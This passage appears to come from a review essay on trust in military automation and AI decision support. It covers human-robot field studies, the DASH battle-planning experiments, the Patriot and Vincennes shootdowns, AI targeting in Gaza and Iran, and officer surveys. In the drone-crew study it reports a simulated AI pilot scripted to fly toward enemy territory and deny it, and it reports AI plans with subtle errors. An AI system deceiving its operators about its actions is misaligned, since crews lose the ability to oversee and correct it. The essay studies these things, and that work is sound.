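| Likability | 0.50 |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.36 |
| Perceived safety | 0.32 |
| Animacy (how much it resembles a living creature) | 0.12 |
| Anthropomorphism | −0.08 |

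The first three correlations were statistically significant and the last two were not. The ranking of the first three is uncertain because, with 55 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.27 to 0.68 for likability and from 0.06 to 0.54 for safety.

A correlation doesn't show that making the robot more likable would make cadets trust it more. They may have come to like it because it did what they asked, or an enjoyable exercise may have raised every rating they gave that day. Cadets in the same squad also saw the same robot succeed or fail, so their answers are not fully independent, and these ranges probably understate the uncertainty.

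The lack of correlation between anthropomorphism and trust is also hard to interpret. Spot looks nothing like a person, and the cadets gave it low scores for humanness. When nearly everyone gives a low score, the scores vary little, which makes any correlation with trust hard to detect. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the same squad would trust a humanoid robot more.

Cadets also saw their orders pass through a skilled operator who knew what the robot could do, so a high score for the robot's intelligence may partly reflect the operator's. Hiding the operator, as in a Wizard of Oz study, would have been difficult on a raid, where the researchers also had to keep the robot six feet away from everyone for safety.

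The cadets' decisions about whether to use the robot might have been more informative than the questionnaire. Cadets made their own plans in the exercise, and some platoons left the robot on standby until they wanted it. The researchers treated this as a limitation because it gave cadets uneven exposure to the robot. But leaving a machine out of the plan is a decision that commanders make and laboratory participants seldom can. Counting these decisions and asking cadets for their reasons would have measured behaviour.

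The survey also covered only squads that used the robot. If the leaders who doubted it most left it behind, the average rating overstates how much the platoons trusted it.

### A crew with a synthetic pilot

In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues had 22 crews of three fly a simulated reconnaissance drone. In each crew, one student, the navigator, planned the route and sent the pilot the speed and altitude for each target. Another, the photographer, operated the camera and negotiated changes in speed and altitude with the pilot. The students believed the pilot was a synthetic agent, but it was an experimenter typing with a restricted vocabulary, which makes this another Wizard of Oz study. The pilot had its own job and could negotiate, so it was more like a peer than an adviser or a subordinate.

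Each crew flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes over two long sessions, a week or two apart. The researchers introduced three kinds of failure. Sometimes a shared display stopped working properly, or the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the crew needed. In the last ten minutes of the final mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly towards enemy territory and deny doing so. Crews overcame about 65% of the first two kinds of failure, but only 41% of crews overcame the cyberattack.

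Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 out of 5 after the first session to 3.54 after the second. The paper is inconsistent about which end of the scale means strong agreement, but its conclusions make sense only if 5 does. The overall effect of session was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.051 in the results table).

The drop in trust may have been appropriate. The pilot had made mistakes throughout, and the second questionnaire followed the mission in which it had lied about its destination. That timing also makes it hard to separate the effect of long experience from that of the recent lie. In the *Minecraft* crews described earlier, trust in the robotic vehicles recovered after a breakdown, but those crews had two more phases to see the vehicles work. A questionnaire before the cyberattack would have shown how much trust had already fallen.

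### Trust and the crew's performance

McNeese and colleagues also report that trust is related to team performance. They used a statistical procedure to sort the crews into low, medium and high performers, based on mission scores, efficiency at each target and how many failures they overcame. They left out two crews that performed well but overcame few failures.

Overall trust did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.715). The pattern of answers across the 25 questions did differ (p = 0.002), so the researchers compared the groups question by question. They found significant differences on six questions, but with 25 questions and three pairs of groups there are 75 possible comparisons, and about four would be significant by chance. The published standard errors suggest that the low-performing group contained only about four crews.

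Only one of the six questions was about the synthetic pilot. It asked whether participants would tell the pilot about their mistakes, though its printed wording seems to merge two questions. Even on this question, the best crews did not report the most trust in the pilot. Medium performers scored 4.35, high performers 3.79 and low performers 3.31, and only the gap between medium and low was significant.

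The other five questions were about the human teammate. Low performers agreed more strongly that they wished they had a good way to keep an eye on their colleague (4.00, against 2.50 among high performers). They were also less willing to admit mistakes that might damage their reputation (3.50 against 4.33). Performance in this experiment was therefore most clearly linked to trust between people. If the pattern is real, a commander who hears complaints about an agent should also check whether the crew is working well together.

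McNeese and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of the effect is unknown. Crews that distrust each other may share less information and miss targets, or crews that miss targets may start to blame each other. Measuring trust after every mission would show whether trust or performance changed first.

Across all crews, people trusted the other human more than the pilot. They were more comfortable giving a human teammate a critical task they could not monitor (3.63 against 2.67). This preference doesn't show that they were biased against machines, because the pilot failed often and there was no comparison with a supposedly human pilot who made the same mistakes.

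### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The students in the drone crews held their roles only for the length of the experiment, but participants in the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) already did similar work for a living. They were mostly air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. In two-week events in Las Vegas, they worked on simulated battles while software developers built AI tools for them, often in the same room.

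Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) describes the first DASH sprint, in which American and Canadian battle managers worked with five teams of developers. The US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) covers the second. The third also included British operators, according to *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, a release from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

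| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Work out what could be done about a target or other problem | Choose a weapon system for a target | Build a full course of action |
| Comparison | Crews without tools, then with them | Human-only and human-machine crews | AI tools and human planners |
| Speed | Crews decided seven times as fast | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes |
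| Amount | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | Not given |
| Accuracy | Errors "on par" with human error | "On par" with human performance | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for humans |

The DASH 1 figure is the time crews took to decide when they had the tools, while the later figures are the time the software took to produce its output. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports a still larger gap in DASH 2, based on remarks by Major General Robert Claude. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times as fast per plan.

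Officers still have to review the plans an AI generates. At three minutes each, checking the AI's ten plans would take an officer half an hour, longer than the human staff needed to write three of their own. In DASH 2, two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, more than any crew could review. The sevenfold gain in DASH 1 is probably a better guide to what a headquarters could expect.

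### Errors in the plans

Claude also said that some of the AI's plans in DASH 2 were not viable, and that their errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example, in which the AI proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. This is consistent with the official statement that accuracy was on par with human performance, since humans make errors too. But software with the same error rate that produces 30 times as many options also produces 30 times as many bad ones. Reviewers may also find a colleague's familiar mistake easier to spot than a mistake in an AI plan that looks complete.

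DASH 3 may have hardly tested errors of this kind, so its 97% figure may not be the large improvement it appears to be. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The organisers also reported seeing no hallucinations, which is a narrower claim than saying the plans had no errors.

The comparison with the humans' 48% is also uneven, because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. If seven hypothetical tools each had an 85% chance of producing a valid plan, the best score among them on a test of 30 plans each would be about 93%, through luck alone. Luck of that size could not explain a gap of 49 points, but the average score for all the tools would be a fairer comparison, and the Air Force has not given that average.

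In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said the organisers had deliberately put the human operators under stress and outside their normal training. People who mostly knew air operations had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. They had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents and work with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew.

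The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. The one-minute figure leaves out the time people spent on this work. The preparation would still be worthwhile if it served many battles, but a real headquarters would have to repeat it whenever its data changed. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

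### What happened to trust

The DVIDS release says that operators' trust in AI steadily increased during DASH 3, but it supports this with comments instead of measurements. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen said that she was sceptical at first, but that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation. Treating a plan as a draft that needs work seems like a healthy attitude. The public accounts do not say how often operators accepted invalid plans or corrected them, so it is unclear whether they kept that attitude after several good plans in a row.

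The Air Force continued the series in 2026 with MASH, a larger two-week event described in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026). It combined tools from the first three experiments and included members of the Space Force. One captain said his team had needed up to an hour for a single task a week earlier and could now finish five or six in the same time. This is close to the sevenfold gain in DASH 1, although the team also had a week of practice. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way and that the first trends showed much faster decisions.

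In another DASH event, a Space Force officer led the crew. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions that researchers collected workload data but gives no figures for speed, errors or workload.

Public accounts of the 2025 events omit how many operators took part, how many plans the organisers scored and who decided whether a plan was valid. The figures come from the service that ran the experiments and hopes to buy the software, and no independent group has published a check of them. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected detailed data on the operators, and publishing those data could settle much of this.

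### Keeping some control in the field

Realism made some loss of experimental control unavoidable in these studies. Researchers can't hold the weather constant on a raid, and a platoon that is free to plan will sometimes leave the robot behind. But other losses were avoidable. In DASH 1, every crew worked without the tools first and with them second, so the effects of the software can't be separated from those of practice. Having half of the crews start with the tools would have separated the two without making the exercise less realistic. In the summer training, the researchers could have randomly chosen which platoons received a robot and compared how the raids went.

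Measuring whether experienced crews catch an agent's mistakes is harder, because a good agent makes few of them. If 97% of its plans are valid, a crew has to review almost 1,700 plans to see 50 bad ones. Exercise organisers can solve this by planting known errors among the real output, spaced widely enough that crews do not start to expect them. Armed forces already use similar software in combat, but nobody could plant bad plans there, so exercises are probably the best place to find out how often a crew that has learned to trust its software would miss one.

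## Records of deployed systems

Inquiries into combat accidents draw on equipment recordings and on what people say afterwards. Investigators already know what the crew should have done, so a clue can look decisive to them when it may have been one of dozens on the screen at the time. The cause of the mistake is also hard to determine without a second crew that faced the same situation under different conditions.

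### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to rely on the system's automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and took part in the laboratory's review of the two incidents.

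Patriot operators must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and the software is more likely to misclassify objects, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an engagement, and crews switched to it. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war trusting the mode more than it deserved.

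The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March when the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed the Patriot's American crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence. Friendly aircraft carry an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) device, which answers a coded radio signal. The Register (2004) reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence linked the shootdown to a failure of the Tornado's IFF. The ministry also described the Patriot crew as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and without equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

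The control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. An operator who sees a missile icon has to query the system to find out why it is there, and has little time to do so. The general in charge of the Army's air defence school described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Patriot crews in Iraq reportedly had a ten-second veto window.

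### The order to make the launchers ready

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so it could not engage anything until someone made the launchers ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries under his command were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready was enough to fire it. The interceptor's seeker then found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile.

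The new safeguard had turned a routine order into the last step before firing. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats both shootdowns as examples of automation bias, because operators acted on the system's classification even though they had seen that some displays were incorrect. Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown doesn't fit this description well, since the director did not knowingly accept advice to fire. The closest thing to automation bias came after the launch, when he could still have aborted the missile. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought he had enough evidence to abort. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight bias and thinks the crew may never have known they had engaged an aircraft.

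The Tornado is a better example, because the crew did act on a wrong classification. But Jovchevski and colleagues require that evidence against the machine's output be available to the operator. The crew may have had very little such evidence, because the aircraft's IFF was not working and equipment was missing. They were also acting as the Army had trained them.

### Why the crews trusted Patriot

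According to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had trained its officers for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had withered. Hawley adds that the Army cut training after 1991 and assigned less experienced crews, who practised fixed drills and learned to trust the system without question.

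The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the board blamed well-known, uncorrected faults in the IFF system. The article also mentions a third incident, in which a US fighter bombed a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked it. The board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

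Part of the difficulty was that there were hundreds of friendly aircraft in the sky and very few enemy missiles. Suppose 20,000 friendly flights and nine missiles pass through an area. If the software recognises all nine missiles but mistakes one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, it will produce 11 targets, two of them friendly. A crew that had watched it handle 1,000 friendly aircraft would have a 90% chance of never having seen it make this mistake. Their experience would give them reason to trust the software, even though almost one in five of its targets would be wrong.

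These flight numbers are invented, but two out of 11 is the real record from 2003. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives it as 18% of engagements and calls it unacceptable. With so few engagements, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The figure also covers the system and its crews together, so it does not show how often crews missed errors they could have caught.

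The Air Force then stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so in practice this ended Patriot's role in the war. Iraq had no more missiles for Patriot to shoot down, but if it had, people whom Patriot would have protected could have died because of the restriction.

The Army later added oversight to its firing procedures and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, yet similar mistakes still occurred when operational tests departed from the script. This is Hawley's best evidence about human performance. It is more informative than a single accident because it involves other crews who had been warned about the problem. But Hawley gives no count of these mistakes, and he may be quick to recognise them because he had predicted such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper.

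### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

Patriot's software was wrong in both shootdowns. In 1988, however, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after misreporting flight data that the ship's computers had recorded correctly.

Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai on 3 July with about 290 people on board. The airport served both civilian and military aircraft, and the flight took off 27 minutes late. *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when its radar detected the airliner. Seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at it.

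The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares testimony with data from the Aegis combat system on USS Vincennes, the ship that shot down the airliner. Aegis tracks aircraft and helps direct weapons. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. Times in the table are GMT, and distances are in nautical miles.

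| Time | Aegis data | What the crew reported at the time or recalled later |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New contact at 47 miles, sending Mode III code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | Mode III only, 6,160 feet at 34 miles | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | The captain's air-defence adviser calls it an F-14, while another crew member suggests an airliner |
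| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles, climbing | Some remember it starting to descend |
| 06:53 | About 11,000 feet at 15 miles, climbing | An operator reads 11,000 feet correctly, and reports of a descent follow |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at 10 miles, missile launch | Crew members remember altitudes from 6,000 to 10,000 feet |

Both civilian and military aircraft use the IFF signal Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The operator who reported an F-14 had seen a Mode II code on a separate indicator. He had selected the airliner on his screen, but the indicator kept receiving signals from the area around the airport after the plane had left. The investigators think it picked up a military aircraft on the ground, helped by atmospheric conditions that carried the signal unusually far. The operator, not Aegis, linked the Mode II code to the airliner.

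The false descent is harder to explain. Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is sure of what is happening unconsciously changes the evidence to fit. Fogarty also thought that an operator might have read out the distance and others took it for the altitude, or that he had confused the two himself. This would have been an easy mistake because the numbers were similar. At 12 miles the aircraft was at 12,370 feet, and only the distance was falling.

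The large screens that the captain and his senior officers used did not show altitude, which appeared only on small readouts at their consoles. Captain Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on his air-defence adviser. The adviser, who later said he had "no reason to doubt" the people reporting to him, accepted the operator's increasingly loud reports of a descent without looking at the readout in front of him.

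Jovchevski and colleagues use the term *weak automation bias* for following a machine without checking easily available evidence. The adviser made a similar mistake when he relied on information from a colleague without checking the evidence on the machine. Teaching people only to distrust computers would not have prevented this.

### Whether Aegis had identified an airliner

Kahn and colleagues cite the incident as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The Navy's investigation doesn't support this account, because its timeline shows no airliner label from Aegis. An operator first labeled the contact "unknown-assumed enemy", and another crew member later tagged it as an F-14. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had advertised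 Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The radar operators couldn't tell how large a contact was.

The Aegis data fitted an airliner better than an attacking fighter. The aircraft was climbing steadily and sending only Mode III. Neither fact proved that it was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed commercial routes. Its speed of about 380 knots was close to an Airbus's normal climbing speed, but F-14s on patrol also flew at 350 to 400 knots. An officer had to combine these clues, and the false reports of a descent hid one of the best, the steady climb.

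The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much this mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. General George Crist, who had ordered the investigation, wrote that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought the report probably did not settle the decision, because an unknown aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield and not answering warnings. He argued that the crew would still have treated it as hostile even without the F-14 label.

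The frigate USS *Sides* offers a rough comparison, since its crew saw the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Some of them recognised it as a regular Iranian passenger flight. The captain noted that it was at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. But *Sides* was not in a gunfight, and the airliner was not heading for it. The comparison shows that a crew could read the evidence correctly, but not that the *Vincennes* crew should have done so under fire.

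Procedures also contributed. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the contact and deciding to fire. *Vincennes* repeatedly warned the airliner by radio, but the warnings didn't include the airliner's transponder code, so its pilots could not easily have known that the warnings were meant for them. Fogarty concluded that the pilots probably weren't listening to the distress frequency anyway, because they were busy with take-off. He recommended including the code in future warnings and considering whether to show altitude on the large screens. These changes would have helped however much the crew trusted Aegis.

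The case also shows that testimony can be unreliable. Several crew members remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet when the ship launched its missiles, but it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. Initial public statements repeated the error. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first described the aircraft as diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. Without the recordings, investigators might well have concluded that the airliner had dived towards the ship.

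Even the recordings are incomplete, because investigators could not extract the actions taken at the consoles of the captain and his adviser. They knew what information Aegis contained, but had to rely on testimony for what the two most important people had looked at.

### Approving targets in Gaza

No comparable public record matches data to decisions for Israel's targeting systems in Gaza. Israeli forces used Gospel and Lavender to generate target recommendations. According to a Modern War Institute article, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) adds colour-coded estimates of collateral damage. The article does not measure how officers responded to the colours.

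In 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Israeli officers sometimes approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds. The Israeli military has said that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts must verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, think the reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under their rules of engagement.

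These accounts are partly about different things. A rule requiring analysts to verify targets does not show that they did. An approval that takes 20 seconds could follow hours of work by other analysts, or it could be the only human check. Commanders can also both accept a low confidence level and leave officers too little time, so evidence for one does not rule out the other. Settling the matter would require records of who examined each target, what they looked at and how often they rejected one.

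Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if officers had no reasonable chance to check, deaths from such approvals should be attributed to wrongful use or deliberate misuse of the system rather than to automation bias. The distinction affects the remedy. Training may help officers who don't read the evidence when they have time to, but it does little for those whose commanders expect an answer before anyone could read it.

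Commanders can increase the number of wrong approvals by lowering the system's confidence threshold, even if officers' behavior doesn't change. Suppose a strict threshold produces a list of 1,000 people, 5% of whom are civilians listed by mistake. Officers who catch half of the mistakes will approve 25 wrong targets. If a lower threshold expands the list to 3,000 people, 20% of them listed by mistake, officers who still catch half will approve 300 wrong targets, 12 times as many. If the deadline stays the same, they will also have a third of the time for each name and may catch a smaller share of the mistakes.

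The experiment that tested Israeli personnel on a replica interface found no automation bias, but its participants judged proposals that the researchers had chosen. It therefore cannot show what happens when real commanders lower a threshold or demand more targets.

Shereshevsky adds that AI could make a war more destructive even if every target is lawful. The laws of war permit attacks on military targets but do not require them, and armies have often attacked fewer targets than the law allowed because they could not find or strike them all. In his example, a human team finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day, which is more than 180 times as many over a year. He presents the argument as theoretical and leaves open whether a determined army would have caused much the same destruction without the software. Testing officers for automation bias could not settle that question,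 because their commanders decide whether to strike more targets.

### Maven in the war against Iran

Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and uses AI to help American forces find targets. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command used it extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Information that had taken hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, and the United States struck thousands of targets in a short time.

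Before that war, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues say the time needed for accurate targeting fell by a factor of 100, but that is also the ratio of the two staffs, so the figure may describe people rather than time. Cutting staff that much may remove clerical work, but it may also remove people who would have noticed that a building had become a school.

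Careful checks are still possible at this speed if commanders assign enough reviewers and give them enough time. But the reported figures cover only speed and volume. Judging whether officers relied too heavily on Maven would also require knowing how many proposals were wrong and how many of those the officers rejected.

Rules on autonomous weapons do not fill this gap. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on these weapons, 3000.09, does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. They also cite reports that Maven includes Anthropic's language model Claude. They want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement, have operators review every AI-generated target at each stage, and keep logs of the system's reasoning.

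Logs of the software's reasoning would help investigators most if they also recorded what the officer opened, how long the officer had to decide, and what confidence threshold the commander had set. The reasoning alone could show why the software recommended a target, but not whether the officer ignored contrary evidence or never had time to see it.

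## Surveys of officers and judgments of blame

Senior officers help decide which systems an army buys and how much autonomy those systems have. Surveys of these officers can show which features of a system raise or lower their trust. Other surveys ask outside observers how much they blame the person or machine that made a decision, which matters to any officer who expects to be held responsible for a strike.

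### How a conjoint experiment works

In a *conjoint experiment*, respondents rate a series of hypothetical systems whose features vary at random, so a fully autonomous system is as likely as a supervised one to be precise, lethal or well regulated. If the autonomous systems get lower ratings on average, the cause is autonomy or chance. Researchers call the difference in average ratings an *average marginal component effect*.

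Suppose officers rate four systems from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), with these invented averages:

| | Human supervises | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers intelligence | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Carries out strikes | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Autonomy lowers the average rating by 0.5 points, from 3.7 to 3.2. The drop is only 0.2 points when the system gathers intelligence, but 0.8 when it carries out strikes. Researchers have to look at combinations of features to find such differences.

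### What war college officers said they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include many future generals and admirals. Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, ran it in October 2023. Nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings, according to *Trust but Verify*, his summary of the study for the Modern War Institute.

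Each officer rated nine systems. The descriptions differed in the system's platform, purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian casualties, friendly soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted it. Lushenko rescaled the five-point ratings to run from 0 to 1, so an effect of 0.10 is about 0.4 points on the original scale.

| Change in the system | Effect on trust (0 to 1) |
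|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Fully autonomous instead of shared human-machine control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Full autonomy reduced trust further when the system carried out strikes. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control.

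The size of each effect depends on the range the researcher chose, so the results don't show that civilian casualties matter almost three times as much as precision. Casualties ranged from almost none to a level that one officer put at 1,000 to 2,000. With a maximum of 20, their effect would presumably have been much smaller.

The officers wanted some regulation but hardly cared whether it was international or American. Average trust was 0.67 with international regulation and 0.66 with American regulation, although Lushenko emphasises the international kind. Neither the platform nor which other country had adopted the system made a detectable difference. However, each of the six countries appeared in only about 135 ratings, so the survey could have missed a modest effect.

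The scenario also fits the title poorly, because it described US Army forces that had adopted a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary and did not mention an adviser in a war room. Lushenko argues that officers' attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and suggests that researchers who disagree should write scenarios about strategic decisions.

A more basic problem is that the descriptions included the results. Trust matters when the outcome is uncertain, but these officers already knew how many civilians had been harmed and how many soldiers saved. Their ratings may partly measure approval of what the system had done.

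### Level of war and human oversight

A separate experiment, at the same colleges in the same month, did vary the level of war. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) reports randomly assigning officers to one of five scenarios. Four combined tactical or strategic decisions with human or machine oversight, and the fifth, a baseline, specified neither the level of war nor the type of oversight.

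For strategic decisions, trust was 10.5% below the baseline when humans oversaw the AI and 18.8% below it when machines did. Officers therefore seem warier of AI at the strategic level, even when a person supervises it. The reported tests compare each group with the baseline and not with each other, so they don't establish that human oversight reduced the drop.

Most surprisingly, support for adopting systems for tactical decisions with machine oversight was about 6.5% above the baseline, and officers supported these systems significantly more than they trusted them. Lushenko calls this arrangement "minotaur warfare" because the machine is the head and the soldiers are the body. It is the closest these surveys come to studying people in the subordinate role.

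Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace a kind of warfare they don't like. The two answers can also be consistent, because an officer who doesn't yet trust a system might still support adopting it if they think the enemy will have one or expect the army to test it first. Officers who thought that other countries' adoption forced the United States to follow reported more trust. But in the conjoint experiment, learning that China or Russia had adopted a system made no detectable difference, so officers with that belief may already have liked the technology more.

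### Cadets and their future commanders

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. According to the Modern War Institute, the cadets trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission.

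*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, examines what shapes trust in AI among junior personnel, whom researchers often assume will trust it. According to Kahn and colleagues, this line of work shows that military respondents trust AI in theory but have conservative views about how it should be used and overseen.

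In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss how attitudes to AI differ between generations. Lushenko said that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI used in strategic decisions. Showing this would require comparing cadets' ratings before and after the training, or comparing ratings from cadets who had the training with ratings from cadets who did not.

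The gap between cadets and senior officers has at least two explanations. Cadets grew up with digital technology, and they have never had to answer for a strike that went wrong. Their trust may fall as they rise in rank if inexperience is the cause, but if the difference is generational, an army can expect its colonels to be more trusting in 20 years. Surveying the same people again later would help to separate the two explanations.

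Some evidence supports a role for experience. *Evolving towards military innovation*, a study of the Australian Army, traces officers' attitudes to automation in command and control to their shared experience of earlier digitisation programmes. Sparrow also warns against deferring to young people just because they are used to a technology, since familiarity can make people not critical enough of it.

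### Australian trainees and armed robots

In early 2019, Galliott and Wyatt asked more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy whether they would deploy in a combat team that included robots (*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2020). The trainees, nearly all aged 18 to 24, considered four levels of autonomy.

| What the robot does | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
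|---|---|
| Needs a human operator for every function | 3.3% |
| Performs some preprogrammed functions independently | 6.0% |
| Makes preprogrammed decisions to use force in set areas | about 32% |
| Meets common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon | about 47% |

The last two figures are calculated from other percentages in the article. The large jump comes when the robot starts to decide about force, which is consistent with the American officers' dislike of autonomous strikes.

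In Galliott and Wyatt's survey, 41.9% of Navy trainees, 48.2% of Army trainees and 50% of Air Force trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with fully autonomous weapons. These figures do not support their conclusion that a significant majority would be unwilling. They may have counted undecided trainees as opponents, as they do elsewhere when they describe almost 52% of Army trainees as uncomfortable with the third robot, a figure that includes the 16.4% who were unsure. An army planning its training should count undecided trainees separately, because a demonstration might change their minds.

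The trainees also rated the importance of possible risks and benefits. More than 86% considered targeting accuracy important and 75.5% considered loss of human control important, but only 59.4% considered accountability problems important. Between 83% and 89% thought it important to reduce harm to civilians, allies and Australian personnel, while fewer than 12% gave much weight to reducing harm to enemy combatants.

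People who rate the importance of each feature of a system separately can call almost all of them important. A conjoint experiment shows more about what they would give up, because it has them judge systems that combine good and bad features, such as a precise system that nobody regulates or a supervised one that kills more civilians.

Some trainees also seem to have reacted to the word "robot". Twenty-seven trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a machine that a human controlled completely. Galliott and Wyatt point out that the Australian forces already use remote turrets and ship defences with comparable functions, and doubt that these trainees would refuse to serve in a unit that had them.

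### Who gets blamed for a strike

Outside observers may judge an officer's decision differently from a machine's, even when the decision is the same. Gall and Stanton describe a study by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people read about a choice between launching and cancelling a drone strike. The strike would stop a terrorist attack but put a child's life at risk. The decision-maker was a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent.

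Participants blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but they blamed the artificial agents about equally for either choice.

The result for the pilot is unusual. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people normally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equivalent. Something about the pilot's situation must have outweighed that tendency.

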